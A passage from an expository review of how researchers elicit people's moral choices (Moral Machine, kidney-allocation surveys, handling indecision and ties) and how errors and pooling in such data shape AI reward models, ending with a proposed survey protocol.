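In *Reply to*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues from the Moral Machine team objected to the wording because the first two answers mentioned killing one group to save the other, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. They noted that the third answer could just as accurately be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately.

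Bigman and Gray had already given 843 people a less attractive wording, in which the car decides whom to kill and whom to save without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. But 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender, and 84.7% wanted it to ignore social status. The main exception was the question about the law, where 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed it. The wording therefore explains part of the support for equality, but little of the support for ignoring gender.

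Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from nine sliders that visitors could use after their 13 dilemmas to show how much each attribute should matter. The middle of each slider meant equal treatment. Among the 585,531 visitors who moved at least one slider, equal treatment was the most common setting for gender, fitness, swerving, and passengers against pedestrians, all of which had counted for little in the original experiment. On the other sliders, visitors still favoured humans over pets, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. The only clear conflict was over social status, where visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but chose equal treatment on the slider.

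The sliders may understate the wish for equality. Each started at an estimate based on the visitor's own choices rather than in the middle, which gave visitors a reason to stay close to those choices. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with only the sliders that each visitor had moved. This check accounts for visitors who ignored a slider, but not for those who moved it only a short way from its starting point.

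The two methods' results for gender are more similar than the 87.7% suggests. When only gender differs, almost everyone with even a slight preference for women saves them. The Moral Machine varied several attributes at once, and gender had little influence. An experiment in which people must weigh attributes against each other can show that one barely matters, even without an option to treat people equally. As Awad and colleagues note, visitors who wanted a car to ignore age could have ignored it in their own answers, and if enough had done so, age would have had no effect.

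The disagreement about age remains, perhaps because participants were answering different questions. Someone forced to choose between two crashes might save the child, yet oppose building cars that estimate people's ages. Bigman and Gray came closer to testing this when they asked another 993 people which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on the situation, such as how many people were in danger, while the other's also depended on age, gender and status. Most people (89.9%) chose the first car. But someone who objected only to the use of status would also have rejected the second car, so the result does not settle the question of age.

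### When a compromise is possible

Many moral problems have a third option in reality that the survey leaves out. For example, someone deciding whether to report a colleague's mistake or keep it secret could give the colleague a day to report it. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, collected 307 similar dilemmas, about half from film plots and half about decisions an AI might face. They added two options to each dilemma, a compromise and an option that changed the terms of the conflict, for instance by bringing in someone the dilemma had overlooked.

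When people could choose among all four options, one of the two additions won the vote in 61% of the dilemmas. Random clicking would give about 50%, because two of the four options were new. The compromise accounts for the difference, winning the vote in 36% of the dilemmas. The other addition won in 25%, the share expected by chance. It made little difference to people whether a human or the language model GPT-5 had written the new options.

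Only 31 people took part in the experiment. Separate groups saw the two-option and four-option versions, so the study cannot show how any individual's answer changed. Five people judged each dilemma in each version, so a few people who prefer to compromise could have had a large influence. The general result is still plausible, because most participants in the war study described earlier also compromised at least once when they could.

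A fitted weight depends on how people who want a compromise answer when they must choose between the original options. Suppose 30% of participants prefer option A, 10% prefer option B and 60% want a compromise. Among those with a clear preference, A wins three to one, a score gap of 1.1. If the other 60% split evenly when forced to choose, A wins only 60 to 40, and the gap shrinks to 0.4. If they all choose B, B wins 70 to 30. Choi and colleagues report how the values behind the chosen options shifted overall, but did not track which original option the supporters of a compromise would have picked.

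Adding an option can also change how people see the original ones. Choi and colleagues cite an experiment by Di Nucci (2013), in which people became much less willing to divert the trolley towards one person when they could sacrifice themselves instead. The answers to the two-option version had apparently depended on self-sacrifice not being offered.

A survey should therefore offer the options that will be available when someone uses the results. A chatbot giving advice can often suggest a compromise. A hospital with only one kidney can't divide it between patients, but it can choose the recipient by lottery.

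### Several priorities in one person

In Flanigan and Si's model, a person has several priorities for a whole decision rule, each with its own weight. One priority might be to save as many people as possible, and another to spread harm fairly.

When a survey asks about a single case, the person first works out what each priority favours in that case. This may depend on what the rule does in other cases, so she considers the possibilities and combines the results, for example by averaging them. She then multiplies each priority's evidence by its weight and adds up the evidence for A and for B separately.

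Suppose the total evidence must be at least 0.25 for her not to be indifferent, and the difference between the sides at least a quarter of the total for her not to be in conflict:

| Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Her state | Bradley–Terry chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | indifferent | 55% |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | in conflict | 62% |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | prefers A | 97% |

The last column applies the Bradley–Terry formula with a scale parameter of 10. The model reduces to this formula when both thresholds are zero and no priority depends on other cases. The formula uses only the difference between the two sides, so the second row becomes a slightly stronger version of the first.

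Some evidence suggests that people do experience such conflict. Flanigan and Si reanalysed the 20 kidney interviews described earlier, looking for signs such as going back and forth, saying that a choice was hard, or hedging. Eighteen participants showed at least one sign, and eight did so in at least two of their three decisions. Phrases such as "I guess" counted as signs, although people also use them when they are not torn. Other comments more clearly suggest conflict. One participant, choosing between ten more years for a patient with a dependant and twenty for a patient without one, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

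### A view that single cases cannot reveal

Suppose a driverless car faces two equally common kinds of crash, one at crossings and one at junctions. In each crash, it can save either a young person or an old person. A participant, Clara, wants young and old people to suffer equal harm overall. Should the car save the young person or the old person at a crossing?

| What the car does at junctions | What Clara wants it to do at crossings |
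|---|---|
| saves the young person | save the old person |
| saves the old person | save the young person |

Clara cannot answer without knowing what happens at junctions. If she gives both possibilities equal weight, they cancel out. Flanigan and Si call such a priority perfectly inseparable, because what it implies for one case depends on the others.

Suppose that equal harm makes up 90% of what Clara cares about and saving the young makes up the other 10%. In every question, equal harm gives her no reason to prefer either person, while saving the young gives her a slight reason to choose the young one. A model fitted to her answers would put all the weight on saving the young, and its recommendation would be to save them at both crossings and junctions.

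| Policy | Score for equal harm (weight 0.9) | Score for saving the young (weight 0.1) | Clara's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| always save the young | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| save the young in one kind of crash, the old in the other | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| always save the old | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The recommended policy is nearly as bad as the worst one by Clara's own standards. Clara's case adapts an example by Flanigan and Si in which someone wants to share goods fairly but also slightly favours a family member.

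More answers would not solve the problem. Another participant, Dan, might care only about saving the young. He would have a stronger reason than Clara to choose the young person, so he would make that choice more consistently. But a model cannot distinguish a weaker preference from noisier answers (see the section on random utility models). Flanigan and Si prove that single comparisons therefore cannot determine the weight of a perfectly inseparable priority, even with unlimited data and even if the researcher knows the priority might exist.

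The proof assumes that people give the same consideration to everything the rule might do elsewhere. Clara might instead believe that cars usually favour the young, and so choose the old person in every question to compensate. The model would then learn that she favours the old, which is also wrong.

Most priorities of this kind do not cancel out completely, and the remaining evidence can mislead. Suppose someone wants the car to save the young person 55% of the time. The best available policy is to save the young in one kind of crash and the old in the other. But because the target slightly favours the young, the person may choose the young when asked about each kind of crash separately, and the fitted model then ranks always saving the young highest. Scored by negative squared distance from the target, that policy gets −0.405, compared with −0.005 for the balanced policy and −0.605 for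 always saving the old.

A researcher who suspects such a view can ask about policies instead of cases. Clara could easily choose between a car that always saves the young and one that divides the harm evenly. Bigman and Gray asked this kind of question in their comparison of two cars. But such questions give no trade-off rate unless the researcher compares many policies that differ in carefully chosen ways.

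### Simulated people who cannot decide

Flanigan and Si studied forced answers separately by simulating 40 people. Each person had five priorities with different weights, one for each attribute, and none depended on other cases. A learning algorithm gave them pairs of candidates to compare and estimated their weights as if their answers followed the Bradley–Terry model. When the simulated people were undecided, they chose in one of three ways that did not follow this model. The researchers then used the estimated weights to pick one of five candidates in new cases and calculated how much value this lost compared with using the true weights.

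| How undecided people chose | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| by tossing a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| by their most important decisive priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| by picking the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small because the algorithm can usually still pick a good candidate with slightly wrong weights. The weights were less accurate, with errors between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error. When people fell back on their most important priority, the algorithm overestimated its weight by an average of 0.13 of the total weight. If the true weights of two attributes were 0.60 and 0.40, an error of this size would make them 0.73 and 0.27, and the trade-off rate would rise from 1.5 to 2.7. Forced answers may therefore be good enough for many allocation decisions but still measure someone's values poorly.

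In a second set of simulations, people could report that they were undecided. This can make learning faster because indecision indicates that they value the two options almost equally. If someone chooses a patient with one dependant over a patient with five extra life-years, we learn only that she values a dependant at more than five life-years. If she cannot decide, she probably values a dependant at close to five life-years.

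With moderately high thresholds for indecision, the algorithm that used reports of indecision reduced the error in the weights to below 0.05 after about 25 questions and to 0.014 after 100 (the maximum possible error is 2). An algorithm that forced a choice still had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even though its simulated people answered exactly as it assumed. Dropping the undecided answers was worse, with an error of 0.34, because it removed the close cases, which are the most informative about the trade-off. Having people say whether they were indifferent or in conflict barely changed how fast the algorithm learned.

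These numbers come from simulations in which people reported their indecision accurately, with some random noise. The algorithm was also given the attributes that mattered, and it chose each question to be as informative as possible. A survey with random questions would probably benefit less from these reports. When the simulated people were undecided about most questions, forcing a choice gave better results than using their reports, but only under the assumption that undecided people could still answer in line with their weights.

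### The case for forcing a choice

A real participant may click "undecided" because it is easier than thinking. Flanigan and Si acknowledge this risk, but their simulations leave it out. If people use the button to save effort, an algorithm that treats those clicks as a sign that the two options are evenly balanced will learn the wrong trade-off rate. For example, tired participants could make two patients look equal even when one has a large advantage.

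A forced answer can also contain information that the button would hide. In the first coin-flip study, people who would probably have used the coin seem to have favoured the more popular patient 71% of the time when they had to choose. Even weak preferences produce a reliable result in a large sample.

The third argument is that an automated system has to do something. A hospital's algorithm cannot leave a kidney unused because the public is undecided, and a car that does nothing will still hit someone. Developers who let people report indecision therefore have to decide how the system should respond to it. The system could follow any slight preference, hold a lottery or refer the case to a committee. A lottery suits people who think it is fair, and a committee may suit people who are in conflict, though its members then have to make the same decision.

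Researchers can get both kinds of answer by asking two questions. Participants could first choose a patient or say they are undecided, and the undecided could then say whom they would choose if they had to. This takes longer, but it separates weak preferences from strong ones. A short follow-up asking why they were undecided could also distinguish people who want a lottery from people who want to skip the question. People who refuse because of a protected value need a separate option, since neither "undecided" nor a coin flip describes their view.

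### Asking people about their priorities and values

Flanigan and Si also propose a method called priority-aware learning. A researcher would first ask people to describe in their own words how a decision rule should behave. People would then compare cases and explain their answers, which might reveal more priorities. The researcher would turn each priority into a formula and use the comparisons to estimate only the weights. In the example, including Clara's wish for equal harm in the model would at least keep the researcher from mistaking her for someone who cares only about the young.

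Turning words into formulas is difficult because a phrase like "spread harm fairly" could mean that each age group suffers half the harm, or that each suffers in proportion to its size. Flanigan and Si suggest that the algorithm should keep several interpretations open and ask more questions when the difference matters. Even with the right formula, the researcher would have to ask Clara about whole policies to learn how much weight she gives to equal harm, because single comparisons cannot determine it. Flanigan and Si have not tried the method on people, so we do not know whether participants would name the same priorities if asked again.

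Moral Graph Elicitation is even less like a choice experiment. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) introduced it in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* as a way to decide which values should guide a chatbot. A language model interviews participants about a difficult request and helps them describe what they think the chatbot should pay attention to. Participants then judge whether one value is wiser than another in that context. Their votes form a graph that links each value to the ones people consider wiser.

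The researchers tested the method with 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. They reported that 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value did not rank highest. These figures measure satisfaction and don't show whether participants would describe the same value in a second interview, or whether the interviewing model's wording shaped the description. Asking which of two values is wiser is still a paired comparison, and people may answer it as inconsistently as a question about two patients. Repeating some interviews and comparisons a few weeks later, preferably with a different language model as the interviewer, would test for these problems. The graph also gives no trade-off rate, because it records which value people consider wiser but not how much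 of one they would give up for another.

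## What these data teach a model trained on them

Developers usually train AI systems on forced choices between two options, so errors in people's answers can end up in the system's behaviour. Some errors fade during training, but others turn into firm preferences that few of those people held.

### From choices to rewards

For each pair in the preference dataset, the software that trains a reward model calculates a loss, which is larger the more the model's scores conflict with the labeller's choice:

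loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

Here r_chosen is the score of the reply the labeller chose and r_rejected is the score of the other one. The fraction is the logit formula used for kidney patients, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the labeller's choice. In the example of the student with the late assignment, if the polite reply scores 1.5 and the rude one 1.0, the model gives the polite reply a 62% chance of being chosen. The loss is 0.47 if the labeller chose the polite reply and 0.97 if she chose the rude one. Training adjusts the model to minimise the total loss, which is maximum likelihood again. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this the most common way to estimate what people value from their comparisons. The main difference from a kidney model is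 that the score comes from a neural network applied to the text rather than from a sum of a few weighted attributes.

Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model but keeps the same likelihood function. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method also assumes people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The method bases a reply's score on how much likelier the assistant has become to give that reply since training began.

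Both methods can turn a narrow majority among labellers into near certainty in the assistant. How far they do so depends on a setting called β, which limits how far the assistant may move from its starting point. In theory, training multiplies the odds of one reply over another by e^(score gap / β). If 60% of labellers prefer a reply, the score gap is 0.41. With β at 0.1, a common value, an assistant that started out giving both replies equally often would end up giving the more popular one 98% of the time. It would match the labellers' 60% only with β at 1.

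### Random errors and trade-off rates

Suppose labellers accidentally give the opposite of their real answer in 15% of comparisons. If 90% of them prefer an option, they will choose it 78% of the time (0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 10%).

| Real preference | Share in the data | Real score gap | Learned score gap | Part of the gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 2.20 | 1.27 | 58% |
| 60% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.28 | 70% |

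Errors of this kind shrink every AMCE by the same factor, so the ratio of two AMCEs stays the same. Large score gaps, however, shrink proportionally more than small ones. Suppose that, when nothing else differs, 90% of participants favour a patient with 22 extra life-years and 60% favour a patient with one dependant. A life-year then has a weight of 0.10 and a dependant 0.41, so a dependant is worth about 4.1 life-years. With the errors, the weights are 0.0575 and 0.282, and a dependant appears to be worth 4.9 life-years. An algorithm choosing between a patient with 4.5 extra years and a patient with a dependant would then pick the patient with the dependant, against the participants' real preference.

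More data would not help, because it would only make the 78% and 57% estimates more precise. The distortion depends on which pairs the dataset contains. If all the comparisons are fairly close, every gap shrinks by about 30% and the trade-off rate stays about the same.

Errors also hide absolute refusals. An option that nobody would choose on purpose is still chosen by mistake 15% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.73 against it. At the learned weight of 0.0575 per life-year, about 30 extra life-years would offset that gap.

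A developer who knows the error rate e can build it into the loss by replacing the predicted probability p with (1 − e)p + e(1 − p). The model then learns a gap of 2.20 from the 78%. This method assumes, as the correction by Clayton and colleagues does, that people make as many errors on easy questions as on hard ones, but the kidney data contradict that. It also treats every changed answer as an error. Keswani and colleagues note that other training methods give more weight to recent choices, which suits people who have changed their minds. To choose between the two methods, a developer needs to know why the answers changed.

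### Training on unstable participants

Keswani and colleagues also measured how well AI models predict the answers of people whose answers are unstable. For each participant, they trained a small neural network that scores both patients and applies the Bradley–Terry formula. It learned from 80% of the person's answers and predicted the rest. They also trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on half of everyone's answers pooled together.

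The personal networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable of the four groups than for the most stable. For GPT-2 the difference was 5 points, although it made more errors than the personal networks in every group. The difference was smaller because GPT-2's accuracy fell furthest below theirs on the stable participants, whose individual views it could not learn from pooled data, not because it coped better with instability.

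Part of the 16 points is unavoidable. If a participant departs from her usual answer to a pair 15% of the time, even a model that has her values exactly right will mispredict her answer 15% of the time. The higher error rate therefore does not show that the networks learned the wrong weights. A better test would compare their predictions with each person's usual answers to the repeated pairs.

The researchers also trained each network on one session and used it to predict later ones. For the least stable group, errors increased significantly over time in three of four versions of this test. For networks trained on the first session, their regression implies that errors rose by about four percentage points over the next four sessions in this group and by about two in the most stable group. Over two weeks, changes in people's views therefore reduced the models' accuracy much less than the inconsistency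 that was there from the start.

These models received eight numbers per patient, except GPT-2, which received a text description of the differences between the patients. A large language model already has a great deal of knowledge, which might help it discount noisy answers or might lead it to rely on its own priorities instead.

### Language models that decide by one attribute

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, tested nine language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on kidney choices from earlier studies. In one experiment, the models compared Freedman and colleagues' eight patient profiles, which combined two ages, two drinking habits and two states of health. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of other attributes, and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. People also favoured younger patients,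 but often chose an older one if the younger patient drank heavily and had had cancer.

Dickerson and colleagues conclude that people combine values more flexibly than the models do. Their comparison cannot establish this, because it compares repeated answers from one model with the average of many people. If some people always decide by the patients' age and others always by their drinking, the average will look like a careful balance of the two. Many participants in the kidney interviews did use strict rules. The experiment does show that a single model fails to reproduce the range of views in a population. In another set of 14 pairs, people chose the less popular patient in 17% of their answers, while the models with reported figures did so in 0.2% to 6% of theirs.

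The models usually agreed with people on easy cases and disagreed on controversial ones. They gave more weight than people did to life-years and to the hours a patient could work, and less to time on the waiting list. Claude 3.5 Haiku even favoured patients with fewer dependants. When the researchers let the models flip a coin, most hardly ever did, even after four rewordings of the option.

In some cases, training on human choices brought models closer to people. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 30 answers from each of 132 participants, then tested the models on ten more answers per person.

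| Predicting people's choices | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| people had to choose a patient | 54–58% | 69–77% |
| people could also flip a coin | 41–46% | 56–66% |

A decision tree and a small neural network trained on the same forced choices reached 78% and 77%, so the language models' pretraining gave them no advantage here. For choices between patients described by a few attributes, small models seem a fair guide to what larger ones can learn from the same data. They are a poorer guide to reward models for chatbots, which must also learn which features of a text matter.

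After training, the language models flipped the coin more often, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the participant had chosen a patient. They also missed more than 75% of the cases where the participant had flipped. If different people hesitate over different pairs of patients, a model that doesn't know whose answer it is predicting could hardly do much better.

Training on a small dataset can also change a model's answers to questions outside it. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained two versions of GPT-4o on economic games such as the prisoner's dilemma. A formula supplied the training answers, which were selfish for one version and followed the rule of acting as you would want everyone to act for the other. The researchers then asked both versions about driverless cars. Both approved of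 cars that save more lives, but only the selfish version became less willing to buy one if it would put family members at risk. A bias in a small moral dataset could spread to other questions in the same way. However, the formula's answers were always consistent, so the experiment does not show what a large model learns from people whose answers are inconsistent.

### When pooling reverses the majority

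Most developers pool everyone's comparisons before training. Suppose three labellers compare chatbot replies that differ in whether they are accurate, whether they are complete and whether they include a moral caution. Two labellers judge by accuracy first and completeness second. If the replies tie on both, they prefer the one with the caution. The third labeller always prefers a reply without a caution, and considers accuracy and completeness only if both replies include a caution or neither does.

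With random replies, accuracy and completeness both tie in a quarter of pairs. When only one reply in such a pair has a caution, the first two labellers choose that reply. In other pairs, the caution doesn't affect their choice, and the reply that has it wins half the time. Each of them therefore chooses the reply with the caution in 25% + 37.5% = 62.5% of the pairs in which only one reply has it. The third labeller never chooses it. In the pooled data, replies with a caution win only 42% of these pairs, and the caution has an AMCE of −8 percentage points, even though two of the three labellers like it.

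*What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that an AMCE can point in the opposite direction to the majority's preference, even if every respondent is rational. *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Elections*, a working-paper version of Bansak and colleagues' defence of the AMCE for elections, explains that it measures how much an attribute changes a candidate's expected share of the vote. Both claims are correct, but the first matters more for moral questions. The AMCE suits a candidate, who wants votes and has good reason to avoid a position that a minority will always vote against. It also suits a company that wants its chatbot's replies to win as many comparisons as possible against a rival's. But someone who uses it to find out whether most people favour a moral caution could get the wrong answer.

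Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that reward models combine people's views in much the same way. They call anything that affects a labeller's choice but is missing from the model's input "hidden context", such as the labeller's identity. If the pairs are random, the data unlimited and the model free to give each reply any score, it ranks the replies by their Borda count. This is the share of comparisons a reply would win against all the other replies, averaged over the labellers. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for each rival a voter ranks below them.

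This is because the Bradley–Terry model, at its best fit and without any penalty on large scores, predicts as many wins for each reply as that reply actually had. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so replies with more wins must have higher scores.

In the example, three labellers each compare every one of the eight possible replies with the other seven, so each reply is in 21 comparisons. The accurate, complete reply wins 17 of its comparisons when it includes a caution and 19 when it doesn't. The reward model will rank the version without the caution highest, and training will push the assistant towards it, although two of the three labellers consider the version with the caution the best of all eight.

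The result also depends on which pairs the developer shows labellers. If a share t of the pairs tie on both accuracy and completeness, replies with a caution win (1 + t)/3 of the time, which is more than half only if t is above 50%. If the chatbot improved until nearly all its replies were accurate and complete, so most pairs tied, new data from the same labellers would teach the reward model to favour cautions even though no labeller had changed their mind.

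Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labellers who understand this have a reason to exaggerate. If the first two labellers pretended that the caution was their top priority, it would win 67% of the time.

Pooling can also override a minority with much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most users come from wealthy families and prefer replies that leave out a grant for students on low incomes, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80% of users gain one unit of benefit from the shorter reply and 20% lose 50 units because they never hear of the grant. Users lose 9.2 units on average, but the shorter reply wins 80% of comparisons. Asking users to rate how useful each reply was could reveal the loss, because fitting a model to the ratings by least squares recovers the average benefit if people use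 the scale in the same way.

Their remedy is to train a model that gives each reply a range of possible scores. They tested it on data from Anthropic in which some labellers had judged how helpful replies were and others how harmless. The model detected replies on which the two standards conflicted. When the researchers penalised replies with a wide range, the model was much less likely to favour replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. A developer can tell from a wide range that people disagree, but not whose view to follow.

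Wojtowicz and colleagues study how to make that choice once a developer has estimated each person's weights separately. The developer could maximise average benefit, let people vote on each case, pick one person's view at random, or maximise average benefit while capping the harm to any group. Averaging would give more influence to people who answer more consistently, because fitted weights depend on the noise in each person's answers.

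### Ratings, disagreement and ties

The Community Alignment dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* contains about 200,000 comparisons from more than 3,000 people. That is enough to measure average choices precisely, but the same people would have to label the same comparisons more than once to separate disagreement between people from inconsistency in each person's choices.

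Large datasets can also leave out important differences in values. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, report that the same project found much less variation in preferences among 21 leading language models than among people in five countries. If models write all the replies in a dataset and those replies reflect similar values, labellers cannot choose replies that reflect other values.

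Ali and colleagues collected ratings instead of comparisons, asking 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to score chatbot replies from one to five on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. An average of three people rated each reply, and in 85% of cases they did not all give the same rating. For toxicity, agreement within demographic groups was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers do not report how often people would repeat their own ratings.

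They then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, combining conflicting ones in different ways, and used another model to score how toxic the new replies were.

| How the researchers combined the ratings of a reply | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| kept every rating | 0.242 |
| averaged them | 0.229 |
| took the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| used only the first person's rating | 0.146 |
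| kept only replies on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a meaningful signal, but the table supports this only weakly. Averaging removes the disagreement from the data and did almost as well as keeping it. Averaging also did much better than using a single person's rating, as we would expect if much of the disagreement were noise that averaging cancels out. Requiring full agreement did worst, but it discarded most of the data.

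Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 22% more than training on two-point ratings. The two-point ratings came from merging the five-point answers and dropping the neutral ones, so the result shows the effect of discarding information. Participants given only two options might have answered differently. A less toxic model also doesn't necessarily reflect the raters' values more accurately.

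Training models on two qualities at once produced trade-offs. Training for low toxicity alone reduced toxicity by 0.243, but training for low toxicity and emotional awareness together reduced it by only 0.159. Participants had also rated about a fifth of the emotionally aware replies as toxic, so the two goals sometimes conflict. Nobody had asked participants how much toxicity they would accept for a more emotionally aware reply, so the training set-up determined the trade-off.

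Developers also have to decide how to handle ties. They can drop them, count them as half-votes, or extend the Bradley–Terry model to predict them. In one version, the chance that A wins is A's strength divided by the sum of A's strength and θ times B's strength, where θ is a number above 1. B's chance is calculated the same way, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. With θ at 2, two equally strong replies each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time. If A is nine times as strong as B, A wins 82% of the time, B wins 5%, and they tie 13%. Flanigan and Si cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues that used models of this kind to train language models and found that ignoring ties had a disadvantage. Even with these models, developers can't tell from a tie whether the labeller was indifferent or torn.

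### Letting earlier answers choose the next question

Random questions waste much of people's effort. If we already know that a participant values a dependant at between one and nine life-years, we learn nothing by asking her to choose between one dependant and 25 extra life-years. Active learning selects the question that should be most informative, given the answers so far. Here, it would ask her to choose between one dependant and five extra years. If she picks the dependant, she values a dependant at between five and nine years, and the next question is about seven. Three answers narrow the range from eight years to one.

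This simple version cannot recover from a mistake. Suppose she values a dependant at four and a half years but answers the first question incorrectly. The search moves to the range above five, she answers the next two correctly, and the algorithm places the rate between five and six. Better algorithms allow for errors but still rely on assumptions about how people answer.

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when those assumptions are wrong. It simulated people who answered up to 50 questions and compared random questions with two forms of active learning. One chose the pair closest to a tie under the current model. The other, a Bayesian method, tracked many plausible models and chose a pair on which their predictions differed.

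| What the simulated people did | How active learning compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| changed their weights early, with five attributes | the Bayesian method soon regained its lead |
| changed their weights after 20 or 30 questions, with ten attributes | often no better, sometimes worse |
| followed if-then rules while the algorithm assumed a weighted sum | slightly better with many attributes, no better or worse with few |
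| had fixed weights but noisy answers | the Bayesian method was better |
| had weights that varied from question to question | almost no advantage |

Active learning recovers slowly when a respondent changes their mind, because answers that no longer apply shaped the earlier questions and still affect how later answers are interpreted. If someone uses a threshold but the algorithm assumes a weighted sum, it may also skip the pairs that would reveal the threshold because it rates them as uninformative.

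The kidney studies suggest that most inconsistency over two weeks could be noise around fairly fixed weights, which would favour the Bayesian method. But active learning concentrates on close calls, where people contradict themselves most and a change of wording is most likely to reverse the answer. The simulations included no human participants or wording effects. Data from active learning are also hard to reuse, because the algorithm picked the questions to suit one model. Developers should mix in random questions, which they can use to check that model or fit a different one.

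### A protocol for collecting moral choices

A developer could detect most of these problems with a moderately larger survey. For example, 500 people could complete two sessions a week apart, with 40 choice tasks in each.

| Tasks per session | Content | What researchers learn |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | new pairs, at least half of them random | the moral weights |
| 8 | pairs that return in the second session, from easy to very close | error rates at each level of difficulty |
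| 4 | pairs that return in the second session, reworded for half the participants | the effect of wording beyond ordinary inconsistency |
| 4 | a small gap in one attribute against large gaps in the others, or lives against money | who follows a strict priority or refuses to trade |
| 4 | pairs that researchers keep out of training | how well the trained model predicts |

With 500 participants, researchers could estimate the share of matching answers for each repeated pair to within about 3.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell an easy pair from a close one, so they would not have to assume a single error rate. They should swap the patients' positions in some of the repeats and record the layout every time.

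Every task should include an "undecided" option, followed by the two questions suggested earlier: which option participants would pick if they had to, and why they were undecided. Researchers can train on the ties and check later whether people chose "undecided" to save effort, for instance by checking how often they chose it on easy pairs.

When participants refuse a trade, researchers should raise the offer and then ask whether any offer would be acceptable. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy et al., 2026) suggests a way to use such answers. In its model, each person reports how much they value each option and which options they find acceptable. Under one rule, a fifth of the participants can block an option if each of them finds it unacceptable and prefers more than 80% of the options to it. They could block a policy of allowing kidney sales, for example, if they all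 found it unacceptable and considered it among the very worst options, but not if they merely disliked it.

A model's accuracy on the held-out pairs should be judged against how consistently participants answer. Suppose participants give the same answer to a repeated question 80% of the time. If each has a usual answer and departs from it at random, they give it about 89% of the time, so even a perfect model of each person would predict only about 89% of the answers. Accuracy of 85% would be close to that limit, while 70% would mean the model had missed some pattern in the answers. Researchers should also ask participants to compare a few whole policies, because choices about single cases cannot show whether participants want groups treated equally overall.

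For chatbots, researchers can write pairs of replies that are identical except for one or two features, such as a moral caution or a more direct tone. This restores the main advantage of a choice experiment, which is that the effect of the caution can be separated from the effects of accuracy and length. Labellers can compare ordinary replies in the remaining tasks.

The dataset should keep each person's answers together under a code, with the session, wording, layout and response time of every task. If the records were pooled, developers couldn't separate noise from disagreement or find out that two-thirds of labellers like something the reward model penalises. A long list of moral choices may identify someone, so developers may have to restrict access to individual records. They don't need to collect these records from everyone. The survey described here would produce 40,000 answers, a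 fifth of the size of Community Alignment, and its error rates and wording effects could help developers interpret a larger set of ordinary comparisons from similar people.
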